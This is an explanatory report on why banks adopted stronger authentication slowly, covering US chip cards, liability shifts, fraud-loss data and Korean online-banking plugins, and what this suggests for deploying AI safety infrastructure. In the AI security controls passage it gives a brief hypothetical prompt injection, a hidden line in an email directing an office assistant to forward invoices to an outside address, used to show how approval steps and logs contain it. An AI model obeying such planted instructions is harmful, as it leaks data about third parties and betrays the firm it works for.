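# What slow authentication adoption in banking predicts for deploying AI safety infrastructure

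## What is being compared?

Authentication is the check that a person, card, device or program is what it claims to be. A cashier does it by comparing two signatures, and a bank's computer does it by checking a password. Banks and card networks have often kept weak forms of authentication for years after better ones went on sale. The best-known case is the American move from magnetic stripes to chip cards. Hughes (2016), in *The U.S. EMV Chip Card Migration*, described the United States as the last developed country to adopt chip cards built to a common standard, which were then about two decades old. Two other cases are online banking in South Korea, where banks have customers install security programs, and online payments in Europe, where the law now requires stronger checks on the people paying.

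AI safety infrastructure means the shared technical systems meant to keep AI accountable and secure. It includes ways for AI agents to prove whom they act for, marks of origin on AI-made content, and controls on what AI systems can do. Most of it is new, with little history for judging how fast it will spread. Banks' adoption of authentication does have a history, with dates, costs and fraud figures.

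### Secrets that a thief can copy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes digital identity guidelines for federal agencies. NIST's *Glossary* lists three types of evidence, or factors, for a claim of identity: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a card or a phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. If a service asks for two factors, a thief has to steal two different types of evidence.

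For bank security, it matters even more whether the evidence stays the same from one use to the next. A password does, so anyone who records a customer's login on Monday can log in with it on Tuesday. This is called a replay attack, and NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* does not count passwords as replay resistant for this reason. The magnetic stripe has the same flaw, even though a card is something you have. It holds a fixed string of data, which a thief can copy onto another card and use to make purchases.

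The customer's device can solve this problem by proving that it holds a secret without sending the secret. NIST calls this a challenge-response protocol. The bank sends a random number, the challenge. The device combines it with a secret key stored inside the device and returns the result, which the bank can check. Suppose the challenge is 48213 on Monday and 90177 on Tuesday. An eavesdropper who recorded Monday's exchange has a correct answer to 48213, but the bank will not use that challenge again. Digital signatures are stronger still, because the device keeps a private key and the bank holds only a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. Chip cards work similarly. They follow a standard called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, and the chip produces a new code for each purchase, which the customer's bank verifies.

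A criminal can still get around fresh codes by putting up a fake bank site, asking the customer for the six-digit code on her phone, and typing it into the real site within seconds. NIST therefore does not count codes that people type in as resistant to phishing. Better methods tie the device's answer to the address of the site that asked for it, so an answer given to the fake site fails at the real one. Biometrics have weaknesses too, since people show their faces in public and cannot change them after a theft. NIST accepts a face or fingerprint only in combination with a physical device. The chip on a card helps only when a terminal can communicate with it, so a customer who types the card number into a web shop is still relying on a fixed secret.

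### One card payment, and who bears the fraud

Suppose a customer buys shoes for $80. Her card comes from her bank, the issuer. The shop, or merchant, has a contract with its own bank, the acquirer. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks. The shop's terminal sends the card's details to the acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid, the account is open and the customer has $80 to spend, then sends back an approval or a refusal. The money moves later, after the shop submits its approved sales in a batch and the network works out what each issuer owes and what each acquirer should receive.

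The contracts behind this matter as much as the messages. Herbst-Murphy (2013), in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, summarised a briefing in which Mastercard officials explained that the company doesn't issue cards and doesn't usually sign up shops. It contracts with banks, and the banks bind the shops by contract. A network can therefore change the terms for every bank and shop that takes its cards by rewriting its rulebook, without legislation.

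Now suppose a thief bought the shoes. The goods are gone and somebody has to be $80 poorer. The customer sees the charge on her statement and complains to the issuer. What follows may be a chargeback, the process that takes a disputed payment back from the merchant's side. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016), in *Chargebacks*, traced the steps:

1. The issuer consults the network's rules. If they leave this kind of loss with the issuer, it absorbs the $80. Otherwise it starts a chargeback.
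2. The network screens the claim and forwards it to the acquirer, which contests it or hands it on to the merchant. The $80 goes back to the issuer out of the merchant's account.
3. The merchant accepts the loss, or sends back evidence that the sale was good.
4. The issuer accepts that evidence and takes the loss, or insists.
5. If neither gives way, the network arbitrates and decides who pays.

Who bears the loss from card fraud depends heavily on how the thief paid. When a thief used a counterfeit card in a US shop, the issuer used to bear the loss if the shop had obtained approval and a signature and had checked the card. In October 2015 the networks introduced a liability shift, a rule that moves the loss to the party that has not upgraded. Issuers have long been able to charge losses back more easily for online purchases, where the shop cannot inspect the card.

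Hayashi and colleagues gathered data for the year ending in September 2014 from processors that handled more than a fifth of US card purchases made without a PIN. On Visa and Mastercard, chargebacks came to 6.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of sales value, or 6.5 cents on every $100. About half of the chargebacks were for fraud, and merchants paid for 70 to 80 percent of chargebacks of all kinds. That share excludes losses that issuers absorbed without a chargeback, so it doesn't measure the merchants' share of fraud losses.

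The Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* has a fuller count for debit cards, covering fraud losses on cards issued by banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

| Who bore the debit fraud | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

Over the same years total losses rose from 7.8 to 17.6 basis points. The Board attributes the merchants' larger share mostly to the growth of online shopping. The cardholders' share is more surprising, because US law and the networks' rules limit what a customer can lose, and Hayashi and colleagues had described cardholders as rarely liable. Prepaid cards explain part of the cardholders' share, because their holders bore 56.3 percent of the fraud losses on them. But a February 2026 briefing from the Kansas City Fed found that cardholders'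 loss rates were also rising on ordinary debit cards.

When fraud losses are split, each party has less reason to spend money on preventing them. At the 2011 loss shares, an upgrade that prevented $100 of average debit fraud would have saved issuers about $60 and merchants about $38. With chip cards, neither could get these savings unless the other also bought equipment.

### Three kinds of AI safety infrastructure

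An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or sending, on behalf of a person or organisation. Agent authentication is a way for the agent to prove which agent it is, whom it acts for and what it may do. If a customer asks an agent to book a train ticket for at most $60, the railway wants to know that a real customer sent the agent and that it may spend up to that amount. If she gives the agent her password, the railway cannot tell the two of them apart, and the agent holds a fixed secret that gives access to her whole account. Companies have already written protocols for agents that make payments, but agents need authentication for other tasks too.

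Provenance is verifiable information about where a piece of content came from and whether AI made or changed it. For example, a photograph of a flooded high street might be going round a neighbourhood chat group. The camera or image generator can attach a signed record to the file when it creates the picture, and software on a phone can check the signature later. Unlike the code in a chip card, the signature does not answer a fresh challenge each time it is checked, and it is useful only if it stays with every copy of the picture. The easiest attack is to remove the record, because the picture then looks like all the older pictures that never had one. A valid signature also does not show that the caption is true, since the picture may show a real flood from ten years ago.

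AI security controls are measures that limit what an AI system can reach or do, protect it from theft or hijacking, and record its actions. NIST uses the word "controls" broadly, for policies and organisational arrangements as well as technology. For example, an office assistant that reads an employee's email might open a message with a hidden line instructing it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant can draft messages but needs a person's approval to send them, the invoices will not go out unless someone approves, and a log of its actions lets the firm find out what happened. A firm can install such controls without waiting for anyone at the other end to upgrade, but it may have little reason to, because the harm may fall on the people whose details are on the invoices.

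### Four stages of adoption

People may say a technology "has arrived" when engineers have agreed on a standard, when firms have issued the cards, keys or programs, when actual payments or messages run on it, or when firms refuse the old method. Until firms refuse it, the old method remains as a weaker fallback for people who have not upgraded, and attackers can use it too.

At the end of 2016, during the American migration to chip cards, 52.2 percent of major-brand US cards had chips, but chips handled only 18.61 percent of in-person payments, according to Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*. Much of the gap arises because a chip payment needs both a chip card and a terminal that reads it. In a hypothetical case where 60 percent of cards have chips, 50 percent of terminals can read them, and the two are independent, only 30 percent of payments use the chip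 (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If they aren't independent, the figure could reach 50 percent when customers with chip cards shop where the new terminals are, or fall to 10 percent when they mostly shop elsewhere. A system that needs three separate upgrades, each 80 percent complete and independent of the others, works only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). Provenance is a system of this sort, since the tool that makes a picture, the platform that carries it and the software that displays it all have to support provenance.

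Adoption figures also depend on whether they measure cards or payments. EMVCo, which maintains the chip standard, notes that its usage figures cover twelve months and can lag during a rollout, while a count of cards describes a single day. This lag may explain part of the American gap in 2016. Use can also exceed issuance. At the end of 2025, EMVCo counted chips on just over 70 percent of cards worldwide but in more than 97 percent of in-person payments, presumably because cards without chips are seldom used. In the United States, chip payments had reached 93.51 percent of in-person payments about ten years after the liability shift, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions.

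Banks that issued chip cards went on accepting the magnetic stripe. *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (Alter and Neumann, 2015) explains that issuers had to leave the stripe on the new cards because many shops could read nothing else. While it stayed there, malicious software on a shop's till could still collect data that could be used to make counterfeit cards, even from customers whose banks had upgraded. Mastercard has now set dates for ending the stripe. Under its timetable, described in *Swiping left on magnetic stripes* (Hyman, 2026), no new credit or debit cards will have stripes by 2029 and none will be left by 2033, with prepaid cards in the United States and Canada exempt for now. Terminals in most of the world may drop the swipe from April 2029, but American ones must keep it. The EMV standard came in during the late 1990s, so on this timetable it will take about 35 years to go from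 the standard to refusing the stripe, with some exceptions remaining.

Agent authentication was near the start of that process in early 2026. NIST opened a programme on standards for AI agents that February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury described a related NIST project, open for comment until April 2, on how existing identity standards might apply to agents.

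### The question

This report considers whether the reasons banks upgraded late also hold for AI, and whether the remedies that ended the delays would work there. The answers may differ. AI companies might put off upgrades because much of the loss falls on other people, as it did in banking, yet have no equivalent of a card network whose rules bind everyone involved. Or the old reasons might be weaker. Alter and Neumann counted about 1.2 billion cards and 12 million terminals for Americans to replace, whereas a good deal of AI safety infrastructure is software that a company can update overnight. If the reasons are weaker, a forecast based on banking would be too slow. Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing, in each case, who bore the losses, who would have paid for the upgrade, and whether anyone could turn away those who had not made it.

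## Why did chip cards take so long in the United States, and what did the liability shift do?

Europay, Mastercard and Visa wrote the specifications for chip cards in the 1990s, and European banks were using them within about ten years. Britain began its migration in 2002 and had nearly finished in 2006, according to *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018). France announced a national rollout in 2003 and finished it by the end of 2006. Mexico started in 2006 and Canada in 2008.

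The American networks had set no date by then. Visa announced its plan in August 2011 and Mastercard in January 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016). American Express and Discover made similar announcements around the same time, and all four chose October 2015 for the liability shift in shops. Governments in other countries had often led or ordered the change (Hayashi 2025, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*), but in the United States the industry ran it.

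The liability shift for fuel pumps was first set for October 2017, later than for other merchants, because pumps are difficult and expensive to upgrade. Visa then moved the date to 1 October 2020, saying in *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed* that chip equipment for pumps was not ready. *Card Firms Postpone EMV Deadline* (Blom, 2020) reported that NACS, the trade association for convenience and fuel retailers, asked for another delay during the pandemic and that all four networks agreed. Visa (2020) set the new date at 17 April 2021, though Hayashi's 2025 briefing still gives October 2020, the date Visa abandoned. Many stations were expected to miss the 2021 date too, and American Banker's *EMV deadline nears for gas stations, but many won't make it* listed cost, hardware availability and certification among the obstacles.

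The United States went more than a decade without a date for the liability shift, then took almost ten years to get from Visa's announcement to the last deadline. The two periods need different explanations. For example, queues for certifying terminals can't explain why nobody set a date in 2005.

### More than a decade without a date

Replacing the cards and terminals was expensive. Estimates collected by the Congressional Research Service ranged from $6 billion to $8 billion, with merchants paying about three-quarters. A stripe card cost 25 to 50 cents to make, while a chip card cost $1 to $4. A chip terminal cost roughly $100 to $600, compared with $50 to $100 for a single stripe reader. The issuers' quarter works out to about $1.40 to $1.80 for each of the 1.1 billion cards then in use.

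Merchants stood to gain little from their three-quarters of the cost, because issuers took most of the losses from counterfeit cards in shops, which chips prevent. Merchants lost mainly on purchases where the card was not present, and chips don't stop that kind of fraud. Hayashi and colleagues found that in the year to September 2014 fraud cost merchants only 1.02 basis points of their in-person sales, or about a dollar in every $10,000.

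Card issuers bore the fraud losses, but merchants had to buy the terminals, so a shop that adopted chip terminals early would mostly have saved money for its customers' banks.

Cooper and Zywicki, in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, argued that the slow American move to chip cards was probably efficient. Telephone lines in Britain and continental Europe were slow and expensive, so issuers might take hours or days to approve or reject a payment. Chips and PINs made up for that by allowing the check to happen at the counter. American lines were fast and cheap, so networks could check payments as they happened and analyse the data for signs of fraud. They also argued that a payment system should not aim for zero fraud, because preventing the last frauds costs more than the money lost to them.

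This explains well why Americans needed chips less than Europeans did in 2000, but it is less convincing for the years just before 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service, since 2003 the United States had accounted for about a quarter of the world's card payments but about half of its card fraud losses, and fraud on US bank credit cards rose 70 percent between 2004 and 2010. Some of this fraud came from countries that had adopted chips. British chip cards still had a magnetic stripe, which thieves copied onto cards they could use where shops still swiped.

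American credit card fraud came to $5.33 billion in 2012. If, as a guess, chips could have removed a quarter of it, they would have saved roughly $1.3 billion a year. An upgrade costing $6 billion to $8 billion would then have paid for itself in four and a half to six years, or more slowly if thieves moved to online shops. The country as a whole had a moderate case for upgrading, but merchants, who lost about a dollar in every $10,000 to fraud, had almost no reason to do so. Cooper and Zywicki's point about efficiency does not remove that mismatch, though they approve of how the card networks dealt with it. The liability shift left each merchant to weigh its own fraud against its own costs, which it knew better than a regulator would.

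### Four years' notice

Setting a deadline exposed problems that nobody had needed to solve before, including one with debit cards. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation II, requires every debit card to carry at least two unaffiliated networks. Visa and Mastercard held the rights to the chip technology and could have met the rule by sharing it only with each other or a few chosen partners, which would have put the smaller domestic debit networks at a disadvantage. After a long argument, they agreed to license the necessary identifier free of charge. The Congressional Research Service dated the settlement to July 2013, while Hayashi and colleagues put the first agreements with individual networks in February 2014, perhaps because the companies agreed on the principle before signing contracts. Either way, at most 27 months remained before the deadline.

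Retailers also sued over debit card fees because they thought the Federal Reserve's cap on what merchants pay was too high. A judge rejected the rules in July 2013, an appeals court restored them in March 2014, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2015. Some issuers seem to have hesitated to replace their debit cards before they knew how much the cards would earn. The Congressional Research Service estimated that issuers lost more than three years of planning time on debit because of this case and the other disputes. The delay carried a known risk, because fraud had moved to debit cards in Canada when banks there upgraded credit cards first.

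Retailers and banks also disagreed about PINs. A chip makes a card hard to copy but doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen one. A PIN does, unless the thief has learned it. Retailers wanted PINs on American chip cards, but most issuers chose signatures. Cooper and Zywicki suspected the retailers' motives, because merchants usually pay lower fees on PIN debit, and argued that shops with chip terminals had no liability for lost and stolen cards anyway. That is true of Visa's rules, but Mastercard, American Express and Discover shifted losses on lost and stolen cards to the side with the weaker security, and they ranked a chip with a PIN above a chip without one.

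The Congressional Research Service listed the PIN dispute among the causes of delay but did not estimate how much delay it caused. It probably caused less than the debit problems did, since issuers went ahead with signatures despite retailers' objections. The dispute later had a larger effect on fraud than it had on the timing of adoption.

The merchants' worst practical problem was certification. A new terminal had to pass a test before it could process chip payments, and until then the shop was as liable for fraud as if it had not bought the terminal. One New York supermarket chain spent about $700,000 to be ready for the October 2015 liability shift and was still uncertified in March 2016. Banks said retailers had started too late, while retailers said the certifying companies had financial ties to banks, which had no reason to hurry. Hayashi and colleagues noted that processors may have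 certified large merchants first, leaving small and mid-sized ones to pay for fraud while they waited.

Visa eventually gave merchants some relief, which lasted until April 2018. From July 2016 issuers could not charge back counterfeit purchases under $25, and from October 2016 they had to absorb losses beyond the first ten fraudulent purchases on an account.

### How much did the Target breach matter?

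In late 2013 thieves stole customers' card data from Target, a large American retail chain. The breach prompted at least one of three congressional hearings in early 2014 that touched on data theft and chip cards. At the third, members asked whether the industry would meet its October 2015 date.

The breach can't have started the American migration, because Visa had announced its plan more than two years earlier and Mastercard almost two years earlier. No bill in that Congress would have directly changed the migration.

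There is little sign that the breach sped up the preparations. The Congressional Research Service cited estimates that only 7 to 15 percent of US cards had chips when the deadline arrived. Visa counted 159 million chip cards of its own in September 2015, or roughly 22 percent of its cards if it had about as many then as in 2017 and 2019. Merchants were further behind, with about 392,000 locations taking Visa chip cards. Nearly two years after the breach, most issuers and shops had not finished the upgrade. The first debit licensing agreements came only a few months after the breach, but if the Congressional Research Service dates it correctly, the main obstacle was gone before the breach. At most, the publicity may have made the deadline harder to postpone.

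Chip cards would have made the stolen numbers much less useful for counterfeiting, provided that shops required the chip. They would not have prevented the theft, and a thief could still have tried the numbers online.

### The rule, in four cases

The liability shift, which took effect in October 2015, covers payments made in person. Whether the card issuer or the merchant pays for a counterfeit purchase depends on which of them had adopted chip technology.

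| Customer's card | Shop's terminal | Who paid for counterfeit fraud before October 2015 | Who has paid since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a chip | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |
| Has a chip | Reads only the stripe | Issuer | Merchant |
| Has only a stripe | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |
| Has only a stripe | Reads only the stripe | Issuer | Issuer |

Before the liability shift, the issuer paid for counterfeit card fraud whether or not the card had a chip and whether or not the merchant had a chip terminal. The shift changed only one of these four cases, although people often describe it as moving losses to whichever side had not upgraded. When a chip card was used at a merchant without a chip terminal, the merchant's side now paid, so issuers could avoid those losses by issuing chip cards.

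The liability shift ended the stalemate in which card issuers and merchants each waited for the other to upgrade. When fraud involving a chip card occurred at a shop that could only swipe, the merchant now bore the loss instead of the issuer, even though the chip did not prevent the fraud. An issuer could therefore gain from upgrading alone, and each chip card it sent out increased the losses of merchants who had not upgraded.

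Chip cards spread faster than the terminals that accept them, according to Visa's counts. Visa had 481 million chip cards in the United States by December 2017, three times as many as in September 2015, and added only 40 million more by June 2019. The share of storefronts accepting chip cards was 36 percent in September 2016 (Visa, 2016), 59 percent in December 2017 (Visa, 2017), and 80 percent in June 2019 (Visa, 2019).

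The rule left a gap for broken chips. If a chip fails in a chip terminal, the terminal may read the stripe instead, and the issuer generally bears any counterfeit loss. The merchant therefore usually loses nothing by accepting a swipe from a card whose chip seems broken.

### A shopkeeper's sum

A hypothetical shop takes $300,000 a year in in-person card payments, all by stripe. Hayashi and colleagues found that merchants lost 9.24 basis points of their stripe sales to fraud in the year after the shift, so the shop can expect to lose about $270 a year (300,000 × 0.0009). A chip terminal would nearly eliminate this loss, because merchants lost only 0.02 basis points on chip payments. A $500 terminal, towards the top of the 2015 price range, would pay for itself in about 22 months.

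A restaurant with the same sales and a fifth of the fraud (also an invented figure) would lose $54 a year, so the same terminal would take more than nine years to pay for itself. The owner would do better to wait until the old terminal wears out, however much the delay costs everyone else.

Real loss rates varied almost as widely. The table uses the same invented sales and terminal price, but with the loss rates that Hayashi and colleagues measured between October 2015 and September 2016.

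| Type of merchant | Fraud loss on stripe sales (basis points) | Yearly loss on $300,000 | Time to recover $500 | Chip share of in-person sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department and clothing stores | 25.43 | $763 | 8 months | 32% |
| Grocery and drug stores | 12.56 | $377 | 16 months | 46% |
| Travel | 8.96 | $269 | 22 months | 18% |
| Restaurants | 2.99 | $90 | 5.6 years | 13% |

At the pre-shift rate of 1.02 basis points, the average merchant would have lost $31 a year and needed 16 years.

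The last column shows that merchants with higher loss rates were generally taking more chip payments, and Hayashi and colleagues concluded that the more exposed merchants had moved faster. However, grocers were ahead of department stores despite having half the loss rate. Size may also have mattered, since big chains probably got certified sooner.

This calculation leaves out the costs of software, certification and staff time. The New York chain's $700,000 equals a year's fraud on about $557 million of grocery sales at the average stripe fraud rate. But the calculation probably also understates losses at shops with no chip terminal, because the averages include stripe sales at shops that had already upgraded, where issuers carried most of the loss.

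Waiting could also become more expensive. The shift did not yet apply to fuel stations in 2015 and 2016, and chips handled only 1 percent of their in-person sales, but their fraud losses rose from 1.31 to 5.29 basis points. Hayashi and colleagues took this as a sign that thieves were stepping up magnetic-stripe fraud while they still could. For merchants generally, losses on in-person sales rose sixfold. Most of that rise came from the new rule, since total fraud on stripe payments did not rise over the same period.

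During the later postponements, Visa monitored gas stations for excessive counterfeit fraud and let issuers charge back losses at the worst ones. Most stations did not face these chargebacks, so they had much less reason to upgrade their pumps quickly.

In March 2016 two Florida retailers, Milam's Market and Grove Liquors, sued the card networks in what became a class action. Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks* reported that they had received 220 chargebacks in the first nine months and attributed 212 of them to the shift. According to ATM Marketplace, the plaintiffs said chargebacks had cost them more than $10,000 in five months, compared with almost nothing a year earlier. Their lawyer called the arrangement a "massively unfair and intentional Catch 22", since those who gained from the shift also controlled when merchants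 could escape it.

Merchants alleged that the shift cost them billions and that four competing networks had broken antitrust law by adopting nearly identical rules that took effect in the same month. The networks settled for a total of $231.7 million. Visa and Mastercard reached terms only in October 2025, and the court set a hearing for April 2026 on whether to approve the deals. Visa and Mastercard admitted no wrongdoing, and the court had found that the merchants offered no direct evidence of collusion, according to Nilson Report's *Merchants Settle with Visa and Mastercard*. The networks' coordination also made the rule work, because a shop facing four different dates could have put off the decision until the last one.

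### What happened to fraud

The liability shift succeeded in spreading chips. According to Hayashi's 2025 briefing, chip-to-chip payments, in which a chip card and a chip terminal communicate directly, rose from under 5 percent of in-person payments in 2015 to nearly 90 percent in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards. For prepaid cards, the share rose from almost zero to 60 percent. By 2022, almost every in-person payment in western Europe, Canada and Latin America used the chip.

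Fraud did not fall correspondingly, at least on debit cards, and the result depends on the type of network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa, Mastercard and Discover, send one message to approve a payment and another to clear it. They grew out of credit cards, where customers signed. Single-message networks, such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse, do both with one message and grew out of cash machines, where customers typed a PIN. Many American debit cards can use either type, depending on how the merchant sends the payment.

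Hayashi calculated fraud rates for card-present and card-not-present transactions from the debit data that the Federal Reserve Board publishes every two years. The 2023 rates come from *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026).

| Counterfeit fraud on ordinary debit cards, in basis points of in-person sales | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-message networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
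| Single-message networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

On dual-message networks, the early improvement had disappeared by 2021, and only part of it had returned by 2023. Single-message networks got worse for two years, then improved a lot, then worsened slightly. Australia and France had counterfeit rates of around 0.1 basis points in 2021.

The rates are estimates. The Board's figures cover only the larger banks, which account for over two-thirds of ordinary debit spending. They don't separate those banks' in-store and online payments, so Hayashi assumed the same split as in the industry as a whole. An error in that assumption would change the estimated rates, but it would have to be very large to close the gap with France.

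Hayashi suspects that skimming is the main reason counterfeiting persists even though nine payments in ten use a chip. A criminal fits a hidden device to a cash machine, shop terminal or fuel pump to copy the stripes of inserted cards, then writes the data onto a new card with a deliberately damaged chip. The new card works at any terminal that only swipes. At a chip terminal, the chip fails, the terminal falls back to the stripe, and the payment may still go through. Data from FICO, a credit-scoring and fraud-detection company, show a sharp rise in skimmed cards in 2022 and 2023. Hayashi thinks the increase may have begun earlier, which would fit the debit figures, but has no data to prove it.

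A small share of swiped payments could keep the overall counterfeit fraud rate high. In 2021, counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks was 9.1 basis points of all in-person sales. If all of it happened on the roughly one-tenth of payments that did not use the chip at both ends, the rate on those payments would be about 91 basis points, or about a dollar in every $110. This figure is rough because it combines a 2021 fraud rate with a 2022 chip share that covers all networks.

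The missing PINs account for more of the difference. American credit cards never required them, dual-message debit relied on signatures, and in 2018 the networks dropped the signature requirement too. A person who finds a dual-message card can often use it. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on dual-message networks rose from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021 and 4.8 in 2023. On single-message networks it rose only from 1.1 to 1.6 by 2021, although some of them now let customers skip the PIN on small purchases.

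A PIN also helps against copied stripes, unless the skimmer recorded the PIN too. Hayashi and colleagues found that, in the first year after the shift, fraud chargebacks were below 0.02 basis points on stripe payments made with a PIN, compared with 11.05 on the signature networks' stripe payments. Adding a chip to the PIN made little further difference. Chargebacks exclude the losses that issuers absorb, and the PIN data covered only about a fifth of PIN debit purchases, so the true gap in fraud may be narrower. The gap still gives some support to the retailers' side of the old dispute, though they also had an interest in lower fees.

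Chips may still have reduced fraud. In 2016, when both chip and stripe payments were common, total fraud on in-person debit was 2.71 basis points for chip payments and 5.86 for stripe payments, according to the Federal Reserve. For credit cards, the rates were 12.2 and 16.0. Without chips, the 2021 rates might have been far higher, given the growth in skimming. A before-and-after comparison cannot settle this because every American network upgraded at about the same time, leaving no comparison group.

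### Visa's happier figures

Visa reported that the dollar value of counterfeit fraud at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade fell by 87 percent between the quarters ending in September 2015 and March 2019. Across all US merchants it fell by 62 percent, and the rate of all in-person fraud fell by 40 percent.

The 87 percent figure covers only locations that Visa counted as fully chip-enabled, meaning that chip-to-chip payments made up at least 75 percent of their in-person sales (80 percent in 2016). This excludes shops that still process many swipes, which is how counterfeit cards mostly succeed. Thieves may also have moved from chip-enabled shops to others, and the figure would include the resulting drop in fraud but not the rise elsewhere.

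The 62 percent figure is the fairer one to quote because it includes every merchant. Some of the fraud may also have moved to merchants that had not fully upgraded. If the fully upgraded merchants had more than about 71 percent of counterfeit fraud in 2015, fraud at the other merchants must have grown, but Visa did not publish that share. At a share of 80 percent, for example, the 87 percent fall at upgraded merchants would have reduced their fraud from 80 dollars of every original 100 to 10.40. Total fraud fell to 38 dollars, so fraud at the other merchants would have risen from 20 dollars to 27.60, an increase of 38 percent.

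Even the 62 percent is hard to square with Hayashi's dual-message rate, which fell by about a quarter between 2015 and 2017 and was back at its old level by 2021. Several differences help:

- Visa's figures cover its own credit and debit cards. Hayashi's cover ordinary debit cards only, on all the dual-message networks, and credit card fraud may have fallen further.
- Visa's period ends in March 2019. Much of the rise in Hayashi's series may have come after that.
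- Visa measured counterfeit fraud in dollars and Hayashi measured it as a share of sales. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because if sales grew, a fall of 62 percent in dollars would be an even larger fall in the rate.

These differences may be enough to explain why the two sets of figures disagree, but nobody can check because Visa published percentages without the underlying amounts. Hayashi's series is the better guide to whether the upgrade reduced debit card fraud, since it has a stated denominator and covers a longer period. Visa's figures are better evidence that chips work where shops and customers use them.

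### Who ended up paying

On dual-message debit, the liability shift moved fraud losses from issuers to merchants, as the networks designed it to. Issuers' loss rate on in-person fraud fell while total fraud rose, and by 2021 merchants were losing 7.9 basis points and issuers 4.3. On single-message networks, merchants' losses jumped at first, then fell after 2017 along with fraud, and issuers still bear more of the losses than merchants do.

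The rule did not cover customers, but their losses grew too. On dual-message networks, cardholders lost 2.5 basis points in 2021. By 2023 their loss rate had risen by another 0.8 basis points, while merchants' had fallen by 1.0 and issuers' by 0.2. Debit customers' legal protection depends on how quickly they report. Their liability is capped at $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that a card is missing, and at $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the statement, they may face unlimited liability for later fraud.

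Those limits did not change between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggested that customers may have become slower to report fraud or banks stricter about refunds, but left the question open. The Federal Reserve Board reported that cardholders bore 30.7 percent of losses from counterfeit fraud on all debit and prepaid cards in 2023. On single-message networks that year, customers and merchants each lost 1.2 basis points to in-person fraud.

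## Why did Korean online banking stay tied to security plugins?

South Korea started much faster than the American card networks, which went more than a decade without a date for chip cards. By the end of 2000, twenty Korean banks offered online banking with digital signatures, and in 2002 the government made the certificates behind those signatures compulsory. The legal requirement ended in 2015, but many Korean banks still make customers install special security programs before they can log in.

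### A cipher and a browser

In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption. Browsers distributed outside the United States were limited to 40-bit keys, and later 56-bit keys, according to *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011). A machine that tries a billion keys a second could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in 18 minutes. It would need a little over two years to try every 56-bit key. A thousand such machines could do that in less than a day, but they could not feasibly try every 128-bit key.

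A Korean government agency therefore developed its own 128-bit cipher, SEED, in 1998, and the government required public bodies and financial firms to use it. Officials also wanted to protect domestic industry and encourage cryptography research, according to *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a 2025 security study by Yun, Jeong and colleagues.

The Digital Signature Act of 1999 then gave an electronic signature the same legal force as a handwritten one if the signer held a certificate from a government-designated authority. The certificate is a file that ties a person's name to a public key, and the customer signs each transfer with the matching private key. In 2002 the government made these certificates compulsory for online banking and much online shopping.

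Standard browsers did not support SEED and could not fetch a private key from a customer's disk, so banks had to supply both functions as plugins, which are small programs that add features to a browser. Most Koreans used Internet Explorer, so security companies wrote the plugins with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page run Windows programs and reach the computer's files. ActiveX worked only in Internet Explorer, so online banking customers had to use that browser. In 2010 Internet Explorer still had over 90 percent of the Korean market, and smartphone owners could not bank or shop online on their phones.

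More programs followed a theft that the press reported in June 2005. A hacker had used a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, to get the password to a customer's certificate, and had then taken money from the bank. In 2006 the government required banks to have customers install security programs, including anti-keylogging software. Yun and colleagues call all such programs Korea Security Applications (KSA) and the ActiveX generation KSA 1.0.

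Most Korean customers kept the private key for their digital signatures as a file on a hard disk or USB stick, locked with a password, which weakened the advantage that signatures had in principle over the passwords used in other countries. Only 1.8 percent of the 849 people in a 2008 government survey used a hardware token such as a smartcard. A thief could copy the file, much like a magnetic stripe, and then needed only the password. About 63 percent of respondents had used the same or a similar password for other services. Kim and colleagues describe two hackers who stole 450 million won (about $386,000) from 86 accounts by recording passwords. Those passwords also unlocked the private keys, so the signatures gave the victims no extra protection.

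### What customers thought in 2010

Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey in January 2010. Of 401 volunteers, 379 had used Korean online banking, and 80 of those had also used a foreign bank's service. Fifty-six of the 80 (70 percent) preferred the foreign service, and the other 24 preferred the Korean one.

Half of those who preferred foreign banks gave simplicity as their main reason, 39 percent chose compatibility with web standards, and nobody chose security. Among the 24 who preferred Korean banks, 14 said the service felt more secure. Only 12 of the 80 respondents said they would still choose the Korean service if all the services were equally secure. Perceived security seems to have accounted for about half of the support for Korean banks, although the authors thought the plugins improved actual security only modestly at best.

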